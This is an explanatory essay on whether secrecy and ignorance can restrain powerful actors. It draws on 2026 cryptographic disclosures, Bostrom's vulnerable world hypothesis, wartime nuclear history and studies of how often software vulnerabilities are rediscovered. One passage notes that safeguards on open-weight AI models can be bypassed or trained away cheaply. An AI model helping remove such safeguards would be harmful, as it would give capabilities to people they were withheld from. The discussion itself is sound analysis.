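# Can ignorance restrain the powerful? Secrecy, rediscovery and the spread of dangerous capabilities

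## What it means to limit power through ignorance

People sometimes fail to do dangerous things because they do not know how. A government may want a weapon that its engineers cannot design, or a thief may face a lock whose flaw nobody has noticed. Such a restraint is a limit through ignorance, and it works only as long as an actor does not know that something can be done, or how to do it. The idea appears in arms control, computer security and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In each field, the difficulty is that anyone who has the knowledge can copy it for almost nothing, and nobody can take it back.

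A case from December 2026 illustrates such a limit. In a joint statement with its rival OpenAI, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the systems that use it have been safe partly because nobody, as far as anyone has disclosed, had noticed them. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer standards, which these weaknesses do not affect, by the first half of 2027.

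### Four things an actor may lack

A capability is the ability to bring about a given effect, whether or not anyone uses it. An actor without a capability may lack the knowledge that the effect is possible, an understanding of the principle behind it, the practised skill to produce it, or the materials and equipment. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), makes part of this distinction by separating the danger of specific data, such as a blueprint, from the danger of a general idea. Bostrom argues that the idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and that sometimes merely demonstrating that something can be done makes imitation more likely.

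An attack on a cipher shows how the four differ. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures much web traffic and most cryptocurrencies, rests on a mathematical problem that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. It has been public knowledge since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could solve the problem using Peter Shor's method, but how large remained an open question. In March 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by researchers at Google, estimated that the machine would need no more than 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units it calculates with. Engineers would have to build those from just under half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates.

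The team withheld the circuits that make this saving and published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing readers that its maker holds a result without revealing the result. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a group under Keegan Ryan used a bug in the first version to "prove" plainly false statements, and that Google's researchers corrected it in April. Outsiders now knew that an attack needing fewer resources existed, but not how it worked.

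That gap closed quickly. In June 2026, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented a full design. It needs 1,192 logical qubits, compared with 1,175 for Google's, and slightly fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, a member of the Google team, has written that they "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year". These circuits share building blocks with many others, so a researcher who hides one improvement also has to hide related improvements to other circuits.

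The principle is public, but still nobody can carry out the attack. Bischoff notes that the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, less than a tenth of what either design requires. Running either circuit would also take people with the skill to keep hundreds of thousands of error-prone components working together, a scale nobody has yet reached. Some of that know-how is published. Schrottenloher recalls that estimates for breaking RSA, another common system, fell from 20 million physical qubits to one million within a few years. Better circuits account for a factor of four, and better ways of running them on hardware account for the rest. Some of the know-how is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice or from a teacher and cannot get fully from documents.

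So removing one obstacle may change very little or everything, depending on what other obstacles remain. For a state that already had a working machine of the right size, Google's circuits would have been the last thing it needed. For anyone in 2026, they are close to useless as a weapon, but defenders can use them to judge how near the danger is, which is one reason cryptographers normally publish such work. Knowledge that has both beneficial and harmful uses is called dual-use knowledge, and withholding it to prevent the harm also withholds the benefit.

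The same caution applies to headlines about broken codes. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily provide a working way to break a system in use.

### Whose ignorance

In the December 2026 case, the details are being kept from several different groups. The most obvious are rival states, which have their own mathematicians and AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI conceded this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". The public learned little more than that the weaknesses exist. A growing group of insiders falls between the companies and the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed a briefing. Prince gave no details, but told readers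 to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. This is sensible advice for defenders, but attackers could also use it to decide where to start looking.

A developer can try to keep a product's users ignorant. Both companies are strengthening their models' safeguards so that the models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A model with such a safeguard may well have the ability, but its users can't benefit from it. A developer can also try to keep the AI system itself ignorant through data filtering, which means removing material on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it.

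To a user, a model that refuses to answer looks like one that was never trained on the relevant knowledge, because neither gives an answer. The difference matters when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that people with access to the weights can bypass the built-in safeguards or train them away at minimal cost, and that the developer cannot recall a released model. Removing a refusal can expose knowledge the model already has, but if the model lacks that knowledge, someone has to supply it.

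Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holder to others, and releasing a model's weights is a very fast form of it. The lead time is how long the first holder has a capability before others get it. For AI models in general, Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Lead times are often hard to establish, and holders sometimes obscure them deliberately. Anthropic and OpenAI will not publish exactly when each made its discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long the first of them held it alone.

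### Why a powerful actor is the hard case

Ignorance easily restrains a lone amateur, because the amateur lacks nearly everything else as well. A powerful actor is a state, company, large group or AI system with the resources to search for and use knowledge it does not yet have. Such an actor may already have the money, staff and materials it needs, in which case the missing knowledge is its only obstacle, and it is also the actor best able to acquire that knowledge.

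A firm or country that lacks a technology can have its own researchers work on the problem. It can also hire people away from whoever has solved it, buy the finished product and take it apart, or send spies for the blueprints. Bostrom describes all of these as ordinary ways firms and armies lose their advantage. Concealment can also help the searcher, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom conjectures that secrets may leak faster the further ahead their holder gets, so that a country might be unable to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead.

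A powerful actor can also find an answer without being told it, if it can easily test its guesses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts a small example in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026). In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers with advance knowledge of an unpublished Anthropic result, posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a string computed from a text. It doesn't directly reveal the text, but it would later let Hoskinson prove that he had known the title. Michael DeBono then recovered the title with the help of two AI models, more or less by guessing every plausible wording until one matched. A weapon design is much harder to guess than a title, because it has vastly more possible forms and checking a single guess can take a laboratory and several years.

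Powerful actors do sometimes fail to find out what they need to know. Germany's wartime uranium programme had state backing and the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg among its leading scientists, but it produced neither a bomb nor a working reactor. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who with Otto Frisch had estimated in Britain in 1940 how little uranium a bomb would need, thought the Germans overrated the difficulty because they never carefully estimated the critical size, the smallest amount that sustains a fast chain reaction. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes his verdict. If he was right, Germany failed to build a bomb partly because its scientists never did this calculation properly.

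### Telling ignorance from other restraints

The better-known story of German ignorance concerns graphite, but it holds up less well. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, and the practical candidates were graphite and heavy water. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured German graphite and found that it absorbed too many. In the usual account, Bothe botched the experiment, Germany gave up on graphite, and the programme never recovered.

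In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the measurements in the wartime reports. They found that German and American physicists had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which threw off both sides' results. They also found that the German graphite really was worse. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, against 1.4 to 3.4 for the American samples. American manufacturers had an exceptionally clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany was so short of coke that its steel output suffered. In February 1942 the German Army reviewed the country's nuclear programme, concluded that it would not soon affect the war, and passed it to a civilian ministry.

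Ignorance is one of four restraints, along with physical control of materials, law and punishment, and the actor's own choice not to proceed. The German case involved both physical control and choice. After turning to heavy water, the programme depended on supplies from Norway, which Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted, as *Piles of piles* (2020) recounts. The German physicists knew what they needed but could not get enough of it. The choice was the Army's decision of 1942. Law restrains people who have both the knowledge and the means, but it can fail. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

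To tell whether ignorance or something else restrained an actor, we can ask whether the danger would have arrived if the actor had been given the missing knowledge. Park and colleagues come close to applying this test to Bothe. With a better scattering value and the boron measurements that Wilhelm Hanle made at Göttingen a few months later, Bothe could have calculated almost exactly the absorption figure for pure carbon that the Americans used. But the graphite on hand would have been just as impure, which suggests that the scarcity of pure graphite was the main restraint.

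The test gives a less clear answer for the Army's decision. According to the review, producing purer carbon was practically impossible, which was true of Germany at the time but not of the United States. If Peierls is right, the officers were also relying on scientists who thought a bomb had to be much larger than it did. An actor that overestimates a project's difficulty will often decline to fund it, and in the archives this looks like a free choice not to pursue it.

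### What counts as holding

People who disagree about whether ignorance can restrain the powerful often have different durations in mind. One may want a permanent limit, another a limit that lasts for decades, and a third only a limit that lasts long enough to prepare. Cryptography has examples of all three.

Babbush and colleagues count up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoins protected by cryptography that a quantum computer could break. Many of the owners have abandoned their coins or lost the keys, so nobody can move those coins to a safer address. Unless Bitcoin's users change its rules, a temporary delay in developing this capability only postpones the theft.

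Ignorance has to last for decades to protect some stored messages. The US National Security Agency warned on December 2, 2026, in the advisory that Tsai reproduces, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Switching to new standards protects only what people send afterward. If a diplomatic cable or a medical record has to stay private for thirty years, and someone has already copied it in encrypted form, the means of reading it must stay out of reach for thirty years too.

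Anthropic and OpenAI ask for much less. They want to give "defenders time to act", so a secret that comes out in 2028 will have served its purpose if everyone who matters has changed their systems by then. Google's researchers had the same aim when they withheld their circuits, following the practice in computer security of describing a flaw only after the people it affects have had a chance to repair it. Their secret lasted from March to June, far less time than the cryptocurrencies need to migrate. Defenders still have time because the machine needed to run the circuits doesn't exist yet.

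The argument that someone will eventually obtain every possible power counts against the hope that ignorance can limit power forever and, less certainly, against the hope that it can do so for decades. Even if the argument is correct, a secret could still last eighteen months, which may be all the time defenders need.

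## The argument that every possible power will eventually be obtained

Broken into steps, the argument against relying on ignorance runs like this:

1. The capability is possible: the laws of nature allow it and the materials exist.
2. If research continues, someone will find out how to achieve it.
3. Others will then learn it, either by working it out or by getting it from a holder.
4. The cost of using it will fall, so more and more actors can afford it.
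5. Among many holders, at least one will use it.
6. So ignorance does not restrain its use for long.

The best-known support for these steps comes from two papers by Bostrom, one about what people will eventually be able to do and one about what happens if some of those abilities are catastrophic. The argument has fewer steps for a powerful actor, because a state with a large budget can act on new knowledge at once, without waiting for the cost to fall.

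### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives step 2 its boldest form, the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ..."

The conjecture is about capabilities, and several different machines may provide the same one. It leaves open who will obtain a capability, and when. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it, so the conjecture does not support step 5 even if it is true.

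The argument assumes that neglect is temporary. Funding may bring one capability forward and hold another back, but as instruments and general understanding improve, the neglected work becomes so easy that a tiny effort will finish it, or researchers reach the same capability by another route. Anders Sandberg gives examples in *Differential Technology Development*. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters followed a few centuries later. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts. These examples support the claim that capabilities arrive eventually, but not that they arrive soon. They are also cases in which someone did build the machine, so they can't show that this always happens.

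Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult to develop that even endless effort would not achieve it. Or it might be well within reach, but people might never develop it even if they continued research forever. The conjecture also applies only if research continues. If a catastrophe or a worldwide ban ended research, the conjecture might still be true, but we could no longer use it to predict what people will obtain.

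### The urn and the easy bomb

Ten years later, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom attributes the fact that no one has drawn a black ball so far to luck.

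The main illustration, "easy nukes", changes one fact about the past. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough.

Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he would have had to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Few would listen without an explanation, and explaining would spread the secret. A government could shut the physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Someone who thought the ban was wrong would publish. Careless staff would accidentally reveal details, spies would take the secret abroad, and foreign physicists would discover it themselves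 anyway. The authorities could not control the materials either, because glass and metal are everywhere.

Bostrom concludes that censorship is at best a stopgap, which seems right for a discovery like this one. But the story is persuasive because it removes the need for scarce material, large plants and practised skill, which are the other obstacles to building a bomb. It shows how little secrecy can do alone, but not how much it adds when other obstacles remain.

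The physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) nevertheless gives a reason to take the scenario seriously. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, but the energy in a kilotonne of explosive yield would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. One later American warhead cost roughly $8,000 per kilotonne, including development. So the energy didn't make the bomb expensive, and before anyone had studied the physics, nobody could have ruled out a cheap way to release it.

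The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the story. If technological development continues, Bostrom proposes, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

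- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves problems that require states to cooperate, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

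Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Step 5 depends on the apocalyptic residual. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of using a capability, the probability that at least one uses it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. If *p* is exactly one in a million, the chance of use is about 1 in 110,000 with nine holders, 63% with a million and over 99% with five million. On these numbers, almost all the danger comes from the capability becoming cheap enough for ordinary people.

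States are different because they are not picked at random and their decisions affect one another. Bostrom covers them with another scenario, "safe first strike", in which technology gives a large advantage to whoever attacks first, so ordinary fear could lead to war even if only two rivals have the technology. Only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, and it did so in 1945, when no other country had them.

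### Someone, someday

Steps 2 to 4 each imply that a wait will end, but not how long it will last. The total wait is therefore finite, but it could be four years or four hundred. To support the words "for long" in its conclusion, the argument needs estimates of how often people rediscover secrets, how quickly secrets leak and how fast costs fall, but as it stands it includes none.

Even if someone will eventually obtain a power, it doesn't follow that many will. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb four years after the United States did. But more than eighty years after the first American test, only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one.

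### Machines nobody will ever build

The claim that people will eventually make everything that can be made is false if taken literally. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, while any civilisation has finite resources and time. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill fifty slots with parts of a hundred kinds, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. So there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build.

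Sandberg calls this an "uninteresting complaint". The important question is whether an advanced civilisation could achieve every significant capability, or could achieve a missing one if it wanted to. A small group wanting it may be enough.

This is a good reply where many designs do the same job. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all serve as switches in a computer, so a civilisation that missed one of them could still compute. The reply is weaker where very few designs will work. Nielsen thinks it likely that many powerful technologies will never be discovered, however much intelligence or computing power goes into the search. In a later talk, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) allows that discovery may be close to inevitable low in the technology tree, the branching structure in which some inventions make others possible, but thinks it almost certainly is not inevitable higher up,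 where the number of possible designs grows extremely fast.

But a vast number of possible designs gives less protection than it seems to, because experts do not search at random. Nielsen makes this point in reply to the argument that if some easily made form of matter could destroy the world, it would already have arisen by chance. In billions of years, only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules has occurred by chance, but someone who understood water deeply could concentrate on the dangerous ones. Dangerous weapons usually come from searches of that kind, and powerful actors are best able to run them.

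Sandberg's reply also makes the conjecture less useful as an argument against secrecy. Sandberg counts a civilisation as having any capability it could get on demand. Ignorance restrains people precisely when they could find something out but haven't, so on this reading the conjecture can be true while the ignorance persists.

### Paths, demand and restraint

Historians of technology often stress path dependence, the way early choices shape later developments. On this view, whether people obtain a capability may depend on the path they took. Bostrom answers that the path matters only in the short term, and Sandberg adds that most work on path dependence covers short spans of history, while the conjecture covers all of it. Both may be right, but most secrets only have to last for the short term, when the path still matters.

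Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives a current example. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has used this position to restrict sales to China. Nielsen does not doubt that others can replicate the machines, but thinks it might take them well over a decade.

Sometimes few people want a capability. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks the bans have held because demand is very low. Some demand remains, however, and Sandberg appeals to the unilateralist's curse: when many actors can each take a step alone, and their judgements vary, someone will probably misjudge it and go ahead even if nearly everyone else sees that it is a mistake. This is persuasive when thousands of laboratories could do the work,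 but if only three could, all three may well decline.

Governments and scientists have also held back on purpose. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes strategically promising technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, and says that many of them need much more analysis. It is hard to show that restraint caused these outcomes. A 1977 convention prohibits hostile weather modification, for instance, and no army has a militarily useful form of it today. But the cloud seeding that the United States tried in Vietnam was unreliable, so states gave up little by signing.

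Sandberg's own survey of bans found that some worked, mostly where the equipment was large and visible or few people wanted the technology, but none was completely effective. Nielsen responds that an imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as a lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also questions Bostrom's 2002 claim that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop. Commercial potential depends partly on what the public will accept. Public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear power by making them expensive to develop.

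Defenders of the conjecture can always answer that a delayed technology may still arrive, but they then give up any claim about dates. The belief that a technology is inevitable can also hasten it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who warn that such beliefs have real consequences when influential people hold them. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany was nowhere near building one, and most of the scientists carried on after its defeat.

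### Why the order of arrival matters

Even if the conjecture is true and every dangerous capability will arrive, it still matters what arrives first. Sandberg imagines a history in which people had vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas. Differential technology development follows the same idea by slowing down technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divides risk-reducing technologies into defensive, safety and substitute technologies. Encryption that a quantum computer cannot break is a defensive technology, a lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon is a safety technology, and solar power is a substitute for coal.

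Temporary ignorance can therefore shorten the time that the world is exposed. If attackers would obtain a capability in 2027 and defenders will be ready in 2029, the world is exposed for two years. Keeping the attackers ignorant for one more year halves the exposure, and two more years remove it, provided that the secrecy doesn't also slow the defenders. If no defence is possible, the delay only postpones the harm. Bostrom accepts that limit but maintains that a short delay can still help.

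Changing the order requires knowing in advance which technologies are dangerous. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that this is sometimes possible, but Nielsen doubts that the categories are clear enough. A missile shield looks defensive, but its owner might feel freer to strike first. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth promoting, because it could reduce other risks. Nielsen objects that if it helps attackers more than defenders, it makes matters worse. The 2026 talk adds a reason to expect attackers to benefit more. AI might discover threats ten or a hundred times faster, while many defences depend on institutions that change slowly.

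The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks the urn is the wrong picture because it makes invention look random. Each technology builds on others in steps that engineers can explain, so researchers could map the technology tree, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Ćirković also finds the hypothesis ambiguous, since "technological development continues" could describe either an undirected process or one that people steer. Bostrom partly addresses such criticism by suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, or be joined by elastic bands, so that drawing one pulls out others.

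A map of black balls would help governments decide what not to fund. It would also show everyone else where to look, which is the danger Bostrom described in *Information Hazards*. Nielsen believes this has already happened with AI, where early warnings about its dangers seem to have inspired several people to found what became leading AI companies. The map might therefore have to be kept secret.

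### What evidence would bear on each step

Nielsen argues that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. The danger of any one technology also depends on the conditions around it. Fire, for example, is far less of a threat to a city with fire engines and building codes. In 2026 Nielsen therefore proposed asking how vulnerable the world is at a given time, instead of whether the hypothesis is true. The separate steps of the argument are easier to investigate, because each is a claim about the world.

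People use calculation, simulation and experiment to find out whether a capability is possible, but experts can be wrong even about devices they designed themselves. The designers of the American thermonuclear device tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, whose inhabitants have never seen a fire. Only ignorance protects this world, because its inhabitants would find the idea of a world-consuming blaze absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and then any of them could start one. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry.

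No historical record could refute the claim that someone will eventually find a given capability, because someone could still find it later. Historians can measure how long it took people to make inventions that were already feasible, and how often several people made the same one independently. But their sample leaves out whatever nobody has found yet, so it makes discovery look more certain than it is. Studies of how secrets spread use opened archives and spy trials to show how long rivals took to catch up, so they similarly omit secrets that have never come out.

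Costs are easier to follow, through prices, staff numbers and the equipment a project needs. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. A secret weapon has no such market to drive its price down, although its components may have other buyers.

The evidence on whether a capability will be used comes from a few actors who had one or tried to get one. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Bostrom cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Ćirković argues that the number of people who would use such weapons can change, and that totalitarian rule and ideology produce many of them. He concludes that heavy surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch.

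Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of people who would use easily used weapons to cause devastation would help much. He estimates that halving it would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or many thousands. If that uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six factors of ten, halving the number covers only about a third of one factor of ten. A better estimate would require knowing how much damage one person could do with the technology in question.

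## How often secrets are discovered independently

Keeping a discovery secret does not restrain others for long if they soon make it themselves. Independent rediscovery means finding what someone else holds in secret, without learning it from them. People who argue against relying on ignorance assume that this will happen sooner or later. The oldest evidence for it comes from open science, where several people often make the same discovery at about the same time.

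### Simultaneous invention

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. For instance, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas thought that an invention depends heavily on the earlier ones it combines. They suggested that once boats and steam engines existed, somebody was bound to build a steamboat.

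The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and 17 had five or more. Merton argued that many discoveries have only one name on them because everyone else working on the problem stopped when they saw the result in print. Scientists also hurry to publish, which suggests that they expect somebody to beat them if they wait.

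Such lists leave out anything that only one person found, so they can't show how common multiples are. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that Ogburn and Thomas had also grouped together different inventions. They gave the steamboat a single entry, for example, although James Rumsey's boat moved by pumping out a jet of water and Robert Fulton's used paddle wheels. How much this matters depends on the secret. Rumsey and Fulton found the same capability if all that matters is having a boat that can travel upstream. But if the secret is a particular flaw in one program, finding a similar flaw elsewhere doesn't reveal it.

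Merton's counts give a rough idea of what the lists leave out. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, two people for each of 184 and three for each of 61. That is about one triple for every three doubles, which is close to Merton's count of 51 triples and 179 doubles. If discovery is like this, most of what people find has only one finder, and more than a third of what they could find stays hidden. But Price's apple pickers get only one try each. Researchers keep trying, so the useful question is how long the remaining discoveries stay hidden.

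### A model of the wait

Suppose that *n* searchers each find the secret at a rate of λ a year. When λ is small, it is roughly the chance that a given searcher succeeds in a given year. The chance that one searcher fails for *t* years is e^(−λt). If the searchers are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the *n*th power of this, or e^(−nλt), so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − e^(−nλt).

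If λ, each searcher's rate of discovery, is 0.02 per year, a single searcher has an 18% chance of finding the secret within ten years and would need fifty years on average. With twenty searchers, the chance that at least one finds it within ten years rises to 98%, and the average wait for the first discovery falls to two and a half years. So even a secret that is very hard for any one rival to find can be short-lived if enough rivals are looking.

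Only those who actually search count towards *n*, however many others have the ability. Germany's wartime physicists could have estimated the critical size of a bomb, but if Peierls was right, they never did so carefully, so their λ for that secret was close to zero.

The formula also assumes that one searcher's failure gives no information about anyone else's chances. In practice, searchers often have the same training and tools, so they miss the same things. Suppose that half of all secrets are beyond everyone's current methods, while each searcher finds the other half at a rate of 0.04 a year. The average rate is still 0.02, but the chance that someone finds a given secret within ten years changes a good deal:

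| Number of searchers | Every secret equally findable | Half of secrets beyond everyone's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 16% |
| 5 | 63% | 43% |
| 20 | 98% | 50% |

A single searcher does about equally well under either assumption. With twenty searchers, the two assumptions give very different answers, because adding searchers does not help with a blind spot they all share. Anyone using the formula therefore needs evidence of how much different searchers' finds overlap, as well as how fast each searcher works.

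### Two measurements of software flaws

Software flaws provide better evidence about independent discovery than the history of invention does, because two people who report the same flaw have found the same thing, and the dates are usually recorded. A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens security, and it is called a zero-day vulnerability until someone publicly releases a fix. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Intelligence agencies keep some vulnerabilities secret for their own use, which leaves everyone else exposed if a rival finds them too.

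*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research organisation RAND Corporation, draws on rare access to a secret collection of 207 exploits. A private research group had built up the collection between 2002 and 2016, mostly from flaws it had found itself. To measure rediscovery, Ablon and Bogart counted how many exploits in the group's stock had become public by the end of each year, removed those, and started the next year with the remainder plus any new finds. In the median year, outsiders had found and disclosed 5.76% of the stock. With 90-day periods, the median was 0.87%. When Ablon and Bogart treated all fourteen years as one period, the figure was about 40%.

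The 5.7% yearly rate is compatible with the 40% total because the group found most of its exploits much later than 2002. At that rate, 56% of a stock would become public in fourteen years (1 − 0.943¹⁴), but this applies only to exploits held for the full period. Going by the study's yearly counts, the average exploit dated from between six and seven years before the data ended in March 2016, and a steady 5.7% a year would have made only about 30% of such a collection public. The actual share was 40%, or 36% without the roughly 4% that the group disclosed itself. The figures therefore don't show that outsiders find the easy flaws early and that the rest are safer than the yearly rate implies. If anything, outsiders were slightly faster than that rate suggests.

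Ablon and Bogart also followed 127 of the exploits from discovery until disclosure or the end of the data, using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. They estimated a mean life of 6.9 years, equivalent to about 13.5% of exploits becoming public each year if the rate is constant. A quarter of the flaws were public within about eighteen months. The 13.5% is higher than the 5.7% from the yearly count partly because the survival analysis leaves out exploits of uncertain status and flaws that programmers unknowingly removed when they rewrote the code. The yearly count includes such exploits in the stock but never counts them as rediscovered. The 5.7% is also a median, which gives little weight to years with unusually high rates, and the yearly figures varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

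Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records to count how often different people had reported the same serious flaw to the software's maintainers. In the revised version of their study, 340 of 2,679 flaws (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system, whose data ran from July 2015 to November 2016. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

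The lowest rediscovery rate, 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, is probably too low. It is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the project's records list only one finder of Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the code for years. A Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon both found it, within days of each other, in 2014.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ablon and Bogart measured how often other people found and disclosed flaws that a skilled group was trying to keep secret. Herr and colleagues measured how often two people reported the same flaw before anyone had fixed it. People have little reason to report a flaw again once a fix is out, so Herr and colleagues' count often stops after weeks or months, whereas the RAND data used by Ablon and Bogart cover some exploits for more than ten years. Because of this shorter window, Herr and colleagues' rates underestimate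 how often people would eventually find the same flaw.

The kind of flaw probably has the opposite effect. Public reports include many flaws that are fairly easy to find, and a group that makes its living from secret exploits may search where others don't. Data that the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues fit this explanation. People rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws in the data, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two grades. Whether software is open or closed source explains little, since Ablon and Bogart estimated that flaws lasted a mean of 6.5 years in open-source code and 6.9 years in closed code.

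Neither study could observe how often a rival state finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what governments most need to know. A critic on the blog hboeck argues that RAND's yearly figure therefore cannot be the share that outsiders had found, because nobody outside those states knows what is in their collections. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) accepts the limitation but notes that the rate among rival states could be higher or lower than public data suggest. Agencies with different targets may search very different software, in which case public disclosures would overstate the danger from rivals.

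Direct evidence is scarce and weak. One team of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that its discoveries overlapped with other people's less than once a year. Herr and colleagues mention a leaked set of tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws the tools used. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they warn against relying on it because nobody outside the agency knows how much of its stock was leaked.

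### Three secrets with known dates

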